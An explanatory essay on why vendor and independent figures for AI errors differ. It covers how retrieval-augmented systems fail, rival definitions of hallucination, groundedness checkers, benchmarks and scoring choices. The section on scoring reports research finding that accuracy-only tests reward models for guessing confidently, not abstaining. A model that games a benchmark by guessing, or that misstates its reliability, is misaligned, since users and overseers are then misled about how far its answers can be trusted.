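# What Counts as an AI Error: Disputes over Hallucination, Groundedness and Accuracy in Vendor Reliability Claims

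## How AI products answer questions, and the words used for their mistakes

Many companies sell software that answers questions in plain language, for lawyers looking up a point of law, doctors reading a patient's record, or anyone using a search engine. Most of these products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. These programs make mistakes, and the companies often publish figures, called reliability claims, for how rarely this happens. Universities, journalists and evaluation firms test many of the same products and often report far worse figures.

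One example is AI-Assisted Research, a tool in the legal database Westlaw that gives lawyers written answers to their questions, with references to cases and statutes. In 2024 Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, put the tool's accuracy at about 90%. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team based mainly at Stanford University, put it at 42%. Knowing how such a product answers a question helps explain how a gap like this can arise.

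### From question to answer

A language model on its own answers from what it retained from training. That works well enough for the year of a famous court case, but the training text may have held little or nothing about an obscure one, and the model can then produce a year that only looks plausible. Magesh and colleagues compare answering this way to a closed-book exam. Most professional products instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them.

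In the usual arrangement, described in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It cuts each document into short passages called chunks, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the chunk's meaning, and stores both in a database. Cutting can lose information. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system on a common industry pattern and sorted its errors into sixteen types by the stage that caused them. In one example, a cut separated a sentence saying that a firm called Sunrise Holidays had launched an online booking platform from the text that followed. The system retrieved the later text, about "this user-friendly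 platform", and answered that the platform was "not specified".

When a user asks a question, a language model may first rewrite it to include context from the conversation, so that a follow-up such as "explain this concept further" makes sense on its own. The system then turns the question into an embedding too. Some questions have no answer in the documents, and others rest on a false premise. For example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from Westlaw's rival LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The correct response was that no such judge existed.

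The system retrieves the stored chunks whose numbers most closely match the question's. A second model may then re-rank them and drop the weakest. Similar wording is only a rough guide to relevance. For the Wilgarten question, the tool returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, perhaps because of the first name, Luther. Mismatches in law can be subtler, since a passage may contain all the right words but come from the wrong state or decade. The system can also find the right passage and then discard it. Leung and colleagues asked their system which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. It retrieved the passage giving Price's sentence as eight years but ranked it too low to pass on, and wrongly answered Torres, who had received four.

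Next, in generation, the model writes its answer from the question and the passages it has received. It can misread the passages, mix them up, rely on its training instead, or make up missing information. When Leung and colleagues asked for one patient's past medical history, the model answered that he had Parkinson's disease with tremors. The reference answer (the answer a test treats as correct) was that the patient had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. A less obvious error came in response to a question about how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text contained nothing about fundraising, but the model wrote that the company had raised none. It should have abstained, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know." In the Wilgarten case, the model attributed Judge Brinkema's opinion to the fictional judge, then implied in the next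 sentence that a Judge Ellis had written it.

Last, the product displays citations so that the user can check the answer. The citation for Wilgarten's supposed opinion was to a real case, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong.

Even a citation that supports its sentence can mislead readers about where the sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a model can write from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked genuine reliance on the cited document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The researchers added four words to a passage and counted how often a citation moved to that passage as a result. On two sets of questions, about one cited sentence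 in seven pointed to a passage with no other connection to the claim. On another set, the rate was 2.9%. The prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so the difference came from the data. An error rate therefore describes how a system performs on particular test material, and quoting it as a property of the system alone overstates what was measured.

### Three everyday words, one of them unstable

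Accuracy is the share of answers that count as right under some stated rule. Groundedness is whether the sources support the answer, though "sources" may mean the text the model received or the citations the user sees. A hallucination is, loosely, something the system made up. An answer can easily fail on one of these counts and not the others. A system that faithfully repeats an outdated medical guideline gives a grounded but wrong answer, while one that recalls the right date from training and links to an unrelated page gives a correct answer without support. The Wilgarten answer cited a real case, so on the narrowest reading of "made up" it contained no hallucination.

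In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no external cause. Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023) dates the word's use in computer science to at least 1971, and for a time its meaning there was mostly positive. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that computer vision researchers used it for software that usefully filled in missing detail in images. It came to mean a fault once programs began to write. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025).

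Research on automatic summaries gave "hallucination" a stricter sense. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written one-sentence summaries and one by the journalist. Trained readers marked every stretch of summary that the article did not support, and each such stretch counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. For example, one article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A machine-written summary and the journalist's own summary both correctly gave the year as "2016", and both instances counted as hallucinations.

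Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions of this kind when they improved a summary, but they found few. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and material added from outside the article was wrong over 90% of the time. Unsupported and false statements overlapped so much that it made little practical difference which one counted, which may partly explain why the two senses merged.

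In 2022 Ji and colleagues gave the standard definition of hallucination as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They also noted that question answering often has no provided source, and that researchers in that area had begun to judge faithfulness against general knowledge of the world. ChatGPT then brought the problem to wide public attention. When the University of Cambridge (2023) announced "hallucinate" as the Cambridge Dictionary's word of the year, the new definition was that an AI which hallucinates "produces false information", with no mention of a source document.

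Both senses remain in use, and the same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a specialist in general question answering might not, because it is true. Attempts at a formal definition have so far produced more definitions. For instance, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a model's output against its input and training data, and measuring its accuracy about the world separately.

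Specialists have not agreed on a definition of "hallucination" either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish confident mistakes from admissions of uncertainty, and four said they had done so.

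Some would replace the word "hallucination", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and notes the objection that "hallucination" ascribes human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" probably does little better in that respect, since in medicine it refers to patients filling gaps in memory with false stories they believe. Its definition is no more settled, either. NIST's fuller description also includes outputs that stray from the prompt or contradict earlier ones, whereas Kim and colleagues use the term only for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded.

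Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, prefers the plainer words "errors" and "inaccuracies". Dahn (2024) argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that "hallucination" often means only fabrication, and that customers worry at least as much about a real case that is wrong for their question. He is surely right about this, and those customers would learn little from a low "hallucination rate" that counted only fabrications.

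### Who makes the claims, and who relies on them

Companies that sell AI products, including legal publishers, medical software makers and search engine companies, make reliability claims in press releases, interviews and product pages. Magesh and colleagues found that none of the legal publishers' bold claims about their tools came with empirical evidence. Some sellers do test their tools. Thomson Reuters, for example, has lawyers grade answers to hundreds of questions. But outsiders see the resulting percentage and seldom the questions.

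The independent testers are university groups, auditors, journalists and evaluation firms that measure products they do not sell. They have less at stake in the score than vendors do, but also less information and access. A vendor knows what its customers ask, while Magesh and colleagues had to write or collect just over 200 questions and paste each one into the products' chat windows by hand. Thomson Reuters sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms but did not make it generally available for research.

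Buyers lean on these figures when they choose a product, and again when they decide how much of its output to verify. By January 2024 at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun to use AI in some form. Dahn's own advice is to check every answer, even if errors fall to 1%. How many lawyers do so is another matter, and the volumes are large: by August 2024 customers had put more than 1.5 million questions to AI-Assisted Research. At 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have fallen short. At 42% it would be about 870,000. (Both percentages rest on hundreds of questions, so neither total is more than an illustration.)

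Patients rarely see a reliability figure, but a hospital may buy an AI tool partly because of one, and doctors then read the summaries the tool writes. NIST warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment. People using a search engine make a smaller decision many times over when they choose whether to accept the answer at the top of the page or open the links that come with it.

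In 2024, buyers of legal software had two percentages for Westlaw's tool and no obvious way to reconcile them. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), a trade press report, presented both figures and suggested that perhaps only the user could find the answer. It also called for benchmarks that the legal profession could agree on.

Any such benchmark would have to settle five things that together determine the error rate: the reference to check answers against; the unit to count, which may be a whole answer or a single claim within it; the denominator, or the total to divide the errors by; the questions to ask; and the grader, who may be a lawyer, a doctor or another AI model.

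## Deciding what an answer is checked against

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool how long a party has to appeal a civil judgment in US federal court. The answer is usually 30 days. To mark the tool's reply, a tester first has to choose a reference to compare it with. Testers commonly use one of four kinds of reference.

If the reference is the world, the tester looks up the rule and passes any reply that gives 30 days, wherever the tool got the number. If the reference is the text given to the model, the reply passes when the retrieved passages support it, even if they are out of date. If the reference is the citations shown to the user, the tester checks whether the cases or links displayed beside the reply support it, as the AI company Oumi did in a study of search summaries. Citations need a separate check because a system may retrieve ten passages and display only two, which may not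 be the ones that support the reply. If the reference is what the user needed, the lawyer must be able to act on the reply. "Federal appeals have strict deadlines" fails this check because it does not answer the question, even though it is true and any textbook on procedure would support it.

Nobody can check an answer against the world directly, so testers use a reference answer from a source they trust. For one of the Google tests described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), three people verified the answer to each question, and the researchers dropped any question whose answer Wikipedia did not confirm. Liu and colleagues conclude that such tests measure consistency with a particular source from a particular date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. Part of the difference between "false" and "unsupported" is therefore that the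 tester selects the source for the first and the product selects it for the second.

### Separating hallucination from factuality

Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark separates hallucination from factuality, their term for accuracy about the world, and divides hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's input or is not supported by it, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. If the training data wrongly gave the appeal deadline as three months and a model repeats that figure, it has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. A true statement is still a hallucination if the user's document contradicts it or does not support it.

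They argue for the separation partly because the truth about the world changes and is sometimes controversial, whereas a model's own material is a fixed point of comparison. They add that the remedies differ. Getting a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucinations without adding to what it knows, while supplying documents through RAG can make its answers more factual. A test that mixes the two problems cannot show which one a developer has fixed. They therefore reclassify TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many developers have used to measure hallucination, as a factuality test, because the mistakes it catches are mostly human falsehoods that the model has learned faithfully.

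The scheme is hard to apply because developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. Bang and colleagues assume that the leading models have all trained on Wikipedia, generate 5,000 questions from its pages, and count wrong answers as hallucinations. An ordinary factual quiz with the same questions would mark the same answers wrong, so in this test the distinction affects only the choice of questions. The distinction matters more for questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal, *Penapis lusitanica*, where the model should decline to answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 42% of these questions as if the things existed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so for only 7%, but it also refused more than half of the Wikipedia questions.

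Under this scheme, a tool could give wrong answers every day because its training data was wrong, and its vendor could still truthfully tell buyers that it did not hallucinate.

### One definition with blanks to fill in

Liu and colleagues propose a single definition of hallucination broad enough to cover all the others. They argue that anyone who counts hallucinations has already made three choices, often without stating them. The "reference world" fixes what counts as true, the "view" is the part of that world the model can see, and the "conflict policy" determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Given these, the tester splits an output into separate claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. An output *y* written in response to an input *x* contains a hallucination if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one of its claims *c*, where *T* is the labelling rule that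 follows from the chosen world and policy.

In one example, a user says that Freedonia lies on the US east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. Under the conflict policy here, retrieved documents take precedence over both the user's words and the model's memory, so the claim about the capital is false and the output is a hallucination.

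No document gives a figure for the population, so Liu and colleagues label that claim "unknown", and on its own it would not make the output a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues would have counted it as one, because in their study of news summaries they counted everything the article did not support. The unified definition therefore excludes invented details that nobody can check, which are a common worry about language models.

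Liu and colleagues consider the objection that no unified definition is needed, because engineers working on summaries, question answering and software agents have each made progress with their own. They reply that a common structure explains results that otherwise look odd. RAG greatly reduces errors on factual questions that documents can answer, but barely helps when the correct answer depends on the current state of a running program. A model can also become more faithful to documents while becoming less accurate about the world. They concede that people may disagree about how to resolve conflicts between sources and how to split text into claims. Their framework leaves the choice of reference to the tester, so it does not settle which definition a vendor ought to use. It does show that a claim such as "95% hallucination-free" is incomplete unless the vendor states what the answers were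 checked against.

Other recent surveys also differ on what an answer should be checked against. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "plausible yet nonfactual content", which implies a comparison with the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives its own unified definition, which includes a probability threshold, and describes hallucinated information as "not fully grounded or verifiable".

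### How groundedness checkers work

Software can compare a reply with the text given to the model, which is a large practical advantage of this kind of check. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell groundedness checkers, programs that businesses add to their RAG systems to catch unsupported replies, in some cases before the user sees them.

A checker compares the reply with the source passages claim by claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a checker that treats each sentence as one claim. It sets aside sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found," and tests whether the passages support each of the others. For this step, Microsoft trained a model on natural language inference, the task of determining whether a source entails a claim, refutes it, or does neither. Google's checker turns the results into a support score from 0 to 1, roughly the fraction of claims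 that the passages support. The business can then set a threshold and filter out replies that score below it.

Google illustrates the scoring with two short texts about the film *Titanic*. The reply "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It was released in 1997" scores 0.99. If the second sentence is instead "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", the score drops to 0.54. Winslet did star in the film, but the sentence fails because the sources must support all of it. If the checker had split that sentence in two, it would have found support for two of the reply's three claims. A separate setting, the citation threshold, sets the minimum confidence required to cite a passage in support of a claim. The default is 0.6, and raising it produces fewer but stronger citations.

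Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also tests whether the reply addresses the question. In an example from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the source gives London as the UK's capital and Tokyo as Japan's, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is true and grounded but gets a low relevance score. With both thresholds at 0.7, AWS describes any reply that scores below either one as a detected hallucination. The true sentence about London would count as a hallucination, although it fits none of the research definitions of one.

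AWS also sells two versions of the check. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard allows for both. The same reply can score differently in each version, and AWS advises customers who switch to retest their thresholds.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* mixes two references, the facts and the source material. It describes ungrounded output as "non-factual or inaccurate" compared with the source, but the program can check only against the source. In one example, a user asks for the current interest rate and the system replies that it is 5%, while the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The checker marks the reply as ungrounded, and an optional correction feature changes it to "The interest rate is 4.5%", leaving out the date. If the rate had risen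 to 5% since July 2024, the correction would have replaced a true answer with a false one, and the new answer would have passed the check. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, but this makes customers largely responsible for whether the answers are true.

Google's wording is similarly inconsistent. The same page defines the support score as agreement with the supplied texts but also says it indicates the "overall accuracy" of the reply. A business that copied this phrase into its own marketing would be claiming that replies are factually accurate, based on a test of whether they agree with the supplied texts.

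### What the leaderboards measure

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publishes a leaderboard of language models by hallucination rate. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, with instructions to use only the article and infer nothing. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. This tests whether summaries are faithful to the articles, although Vectara presents the leaderboard as a measure of how often models generate "factually incorrect information". A summary that repeats an article's mistake should therefore pass, and one that corrects the mistake may fail.

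When Vectara launched the current version in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Several other models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also exceeded 10%. This may be because such models draw inferences the instructions forbid.

Gemini 3 Pro came first in Google's own FACTS tests in December 2025. FACTS averages four scores, each with a different kind of reference. The Grounding test uses a supplied document, the Parametric test has models answer factual questions from memory, the Search test lets them use the web, and the Multimodal test asks about images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% on Grounding, 76% on Parametric and 84% on Search. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74%, 63% and 64%. The newer model was considerably better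 at getting facts right but somewhat worse at keeping to a document, which a single average would not show. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on Parametric and 73% on Search, so even accuracy about the world depends heavily on what the model can look up.

FACTS Grounding also fails responses that do not address the user's request. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that requires support, but a model could meet that standard by writing almost nothing. When asked to summarise the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report, for instance, it might reply that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". Google DeepMind (2024) included the rule in the original benchmark for this reason, and Cheng and colleagues kept it.

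Two tests can both check answers against supplied text and still give very different figures. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly at Vectara, describes a second Vectara leaderboard, built because of weaknesses in existing detectors. It uses FaithJudge, which shows a judge model (an AI model that grades another's outputs) examples of hallucinations that people have marked. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated 6.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 11.9%. On FACTS Grounding, the same two models failed 26% and 54% of the time. The two tests use different tasks and judge models, and FACTS also fails unhelpful responses.

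### One question under five definitions

The lawyer's question about the appeal deadline shows how far the choice of reference can move an error rate. Suppose the tool gives four replies on four occasions:

- It retrieves and cites the rule that sets the deadline, and answers 30 days.
- It retrieves and cites only a page about some other deadline, but still answers 30 days.
- It retrieves and cites an outdated page, and answers three months, as the page says.
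- It retrieves nothing, cites nothing, and answers 30 days from memory.

The table scores each reply under five definitions of an error. "Unusable" here means the lawyer could not rely on the reply without researching the question again. "Misgrounded" means the reply cites a source that does not support it or does not apply.

| Reply | Invented source | Unsupported by retrieved text | False | False or misgrounded | Unusable |
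|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, valid source | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Right, irrelevant source | Pass | Error | Pass | Error | Error |
| Wrong, faithful to outdated page | Pass | Pass | Error | Error | Error |
| Right, no source | Pass | Error | Pass | Pass | Error |
| **Error rate** | **0%** | **50%** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |

A vendor could report an error rate of 0% and an independent tester 75%, even if they agreed on every fact. "Unsupported" and "false" have no errors in common, so a groundedness checker would flag two correct replies and pass the only wrong one. The two rates of 50% are equal by coincidence, since they count different replies. "False or misgrounded" is close to the rule that Magesh and colleagues used for hallucinations in their study of legal tools. The reply with no source passes under that rule because it has no citation to get wrong.

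Some of these verdicts depend on details. If the tool had retrieved the right rule but displayed the irrelevant page, the second reply would count as supported by the retrieved text, though the lawyer would see the same useless citation. Whether an answer is unusable also depends on the user. A litigator who half remembers the deadline may be satisfied with a bare "30 days", while a junior colleague writing a memo needs the rule.

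### Narrow or broad

The argument for a narrow definition, such as "unsupported by retrieved text", is that it isolates what the model did. In the third reply, the model's answer matched the page it was given. The fault was in the library or the search, and blaming the model would lead engineers to fix the wrong part. Narrow tests also make comparisons between models fairer, since every model can receive the same text. And a company that sells only a model or a checker doesn't control the documents its customers supply. Microsoft, for example, cannot know whether a bank has updated its page on interest rates.

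The other argument for checking against supplied text is that it can be automated. Google's checker takes less than half a second, so a business can run it on every reply, and no lawyer could look up the law that fast. How well automated grading works is less clear. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judge models with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which the raters considered grounded. The two judges they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the raters on 76% and 72% of the responses. A judge that passed every response would have agreed more often while catching no ungrounded ones, which is why the researchers chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Even so, their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 caught 46. GPT-5 also wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 grounded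 ones. Checking against supplied text takes less work than checking against the law, but people still need to audit the results.

The first argument for a broad definition is that users bear the consequences of every error, whatever its cause. If a model faithfully summarises an outdated page that gives a deadline of three months, a lawyer who relies on the summary and files on day 60 has still missed the actual, shorter deadline. A legal publisher also cannot argue, as Microsoft can, that someone else supplied the documents, because it chooses the library, the search software and the model, and sells them as one product.

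Broad definitions have drawbacks. Someone who knows the law has to judge each reply, experts may disagree about what a user needed, and engineers can learn little from the resulting rate about what to repair. These drawbacks are good reasons for a vendor to run narrow tests as well, but they do little to justify advertising a finished research tool on the narrow figure alone, because buyers will naturally assume that figure describes the quality of the answers.

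Vendors sometimes answer that users should check the sources anyway. That works for the second reply, because a lawyer who opens the citation will immediately see that it concerns a different deadline. It works much less well for the third. The cited page is real and gives a deadline of three months, so checking it may make the lawyer more confident in the wrong answer. Of the four replies, only this one could make a client lose the chance to appeal, and a groundedness checker would pass it.

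## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

Two testers can agree on which of a tool's replies are wrong and still publish different error rates, because they divide the number of wrong replies by different totals. Suppose a legal research tool receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 30. It gave wrong answers to 10% of the questions, so its vendor could say that 90% of its responses contained no error. But only 70 of the responses were answers, and 14% of those were wrong. A tester might instead consider only the 40 questions the tool didn't answer correctly, and report that it gave wrong answers to 25% of them.

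### Three scores from one test

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis publishes several such figures side by side. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's benchmark of the same name, which began with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer from memory, without web search. They are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer.

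A judge model then sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain and gives no number, the response counts as not attempted. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect, *p* partially correct and *a* abstained, the three main scores are:

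- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *p* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*)
- net score = 100(*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *p* + *a*)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, and runs from −100 to 100.

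In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised set of questions, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%, with a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up about 69% of the questions it didn't get right (22 out of 32), and that share is its hallucination rate.

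Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy was *x*%, it answered 0.11(100 − *x*)% of the questions wrongly, and its net score was *x* − 0.11(100 − *x*) = 54. Carbon therefore answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining third or so. Asterisks in the table mark derived figures.

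| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions (accuracy) | 68% | 59%* |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22%* | 5%* |
| Wrong, out of all right and wrong answers | 24%* | 7%* |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 69%* | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Because the published scores are rounded, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%, but that hardly affects the comparison. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Anthropic could truthfully advertise the first difference, and Google could truthfully advertise the second.

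If a hallucination rate is published without an accuracy figure, readers can't work out what share of all questions the model answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra answered about 19% of all questions wrongly if its accuracy was 68%, and about 30% if its accuracy was 50%. The true share is probably nearer 19%, because the firm ranked Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

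### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Jackson and colleagues note that almost all tests of factual knowledge report only the share of correct answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this encourages models to guess. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

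The paper describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A signals when it is uncertain, and Model B always guesses. Model B will score higher on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so developers who tune models for such tests will tend to produce models like B.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when guessing improves the expected score. Suppose a guess has a probability *q* of being right. With no penalty, it earns *q* points on average, so guessing always helps. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, the average is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, and guessing helps only when *q* is above one half. If a wrong answer loses three points, *q* has to be above three quarters.

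OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, illustrates the point with two of the company's models. OpenAI tested both on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, some of which have wrong reference answers, and sorted the responses into right answers, errors and abstentions. The first three rows below show the results, and the last three are calculated from them.

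| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of answers given* | 54% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula* | 33% | 99% |
| Net score* | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model declined to answer far more often, and when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than right. OpenAI calls the second row the "rate of hallucination". By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinated 26% of the time, while the AA-Omniscience formula gives 33% for the same responses.

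These 2025 results show that an accuracy score can hide a lot of guessing. They don't show that accuracy tests caused o4-mini to guess, and Kalai and colleagues give another reason why models start making things up. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has finished only its first stage of training to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. They argue that the tests are why later training doesn't stop models from making things up.

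OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty, and giving partial credit for admitting uncertainty when appropriate. It argues that the main tests have to change, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing.

Penalizing errors can favor a model that refuses every question, because it makes none. Jackson and colleagues concede that such a model would have had a net score of 0 and placed fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025, since only three scored above zero. They add that this is rare in practice, as even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. By October 2026 the best net score was 54, so a model that refused everything would have been far behind the leaders.

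A model can more easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI points out that recognizing the limits of its knowledge may be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. A 1% rate is good evidence that a model rarely answers when it should decline, but not that it can answer questions correctly.

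None of the four groups fits a hedged answer, either. "Not attempted" applies only when a response gives no answer, so "probably 28.0, but check a table" would presumably count as incorrect, just as "28.0" would, though the difference may matter a good deal to a user.

### Single claims or whole answers

Each SimpleQA answer consists of one fact, so counting answers is the same as counting claims. Most products give longer replies. A legal memo might contain twenty claims, and a tester can report either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of memos with at least one wrong claim.

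If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 2% per claim, 18% of ten-claim answers and 33% of twenty-claim answers contain an error. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 98% of claims are correct even though a third of its customers' twenty-claim memos contain an error.

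Errors are seldom independent, because one outdated page can introduce errors into everything a system writes from it. If a system writes 100 answers of ten claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the per-claim error rate is 2%. The share of answers containing an error is 20% if each wrong claim falls in a different answer, but only 2% if all 20 fall in the same two answers. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

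OpenAI published both per-claim and per-response error rates for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. According to the news site AIgazine, the company ran thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the responses. About 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure excludes responses with only minor errors. For its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%. The error rate therefore fell by 47% when measured per claim and by 34% when measured per response.

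The choice of unit also affects which style of writing scores better. Padding an answer with safe, obvious statements lowers the per-claim error rate without removing any errors. If an answer makes ten claims and two are wrong, its error rate is 20%, and adding ten obvious truths lowers it to 10%. Shorter answers lower the per-answer rate because they have less room for mistakes, but they may leave out something important.

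A percentage reduction can be even harder to interpret. *Public evidence library*, an online collection of such claims, records that in May 2026 OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 Instant as producing 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 10% to about 5%, or from 1% to about 0.5%. If the figure refers to the number of false claims rather than their share, a model could achieve much of the reduction by writing less. The blog post *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim* treats the figure as a credible improvement but warns companies against taking it as permission to use the model more widely. A company that halves its error rate and doubles its use of the model will have about as many errors as before.

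### What the AI laboratories report

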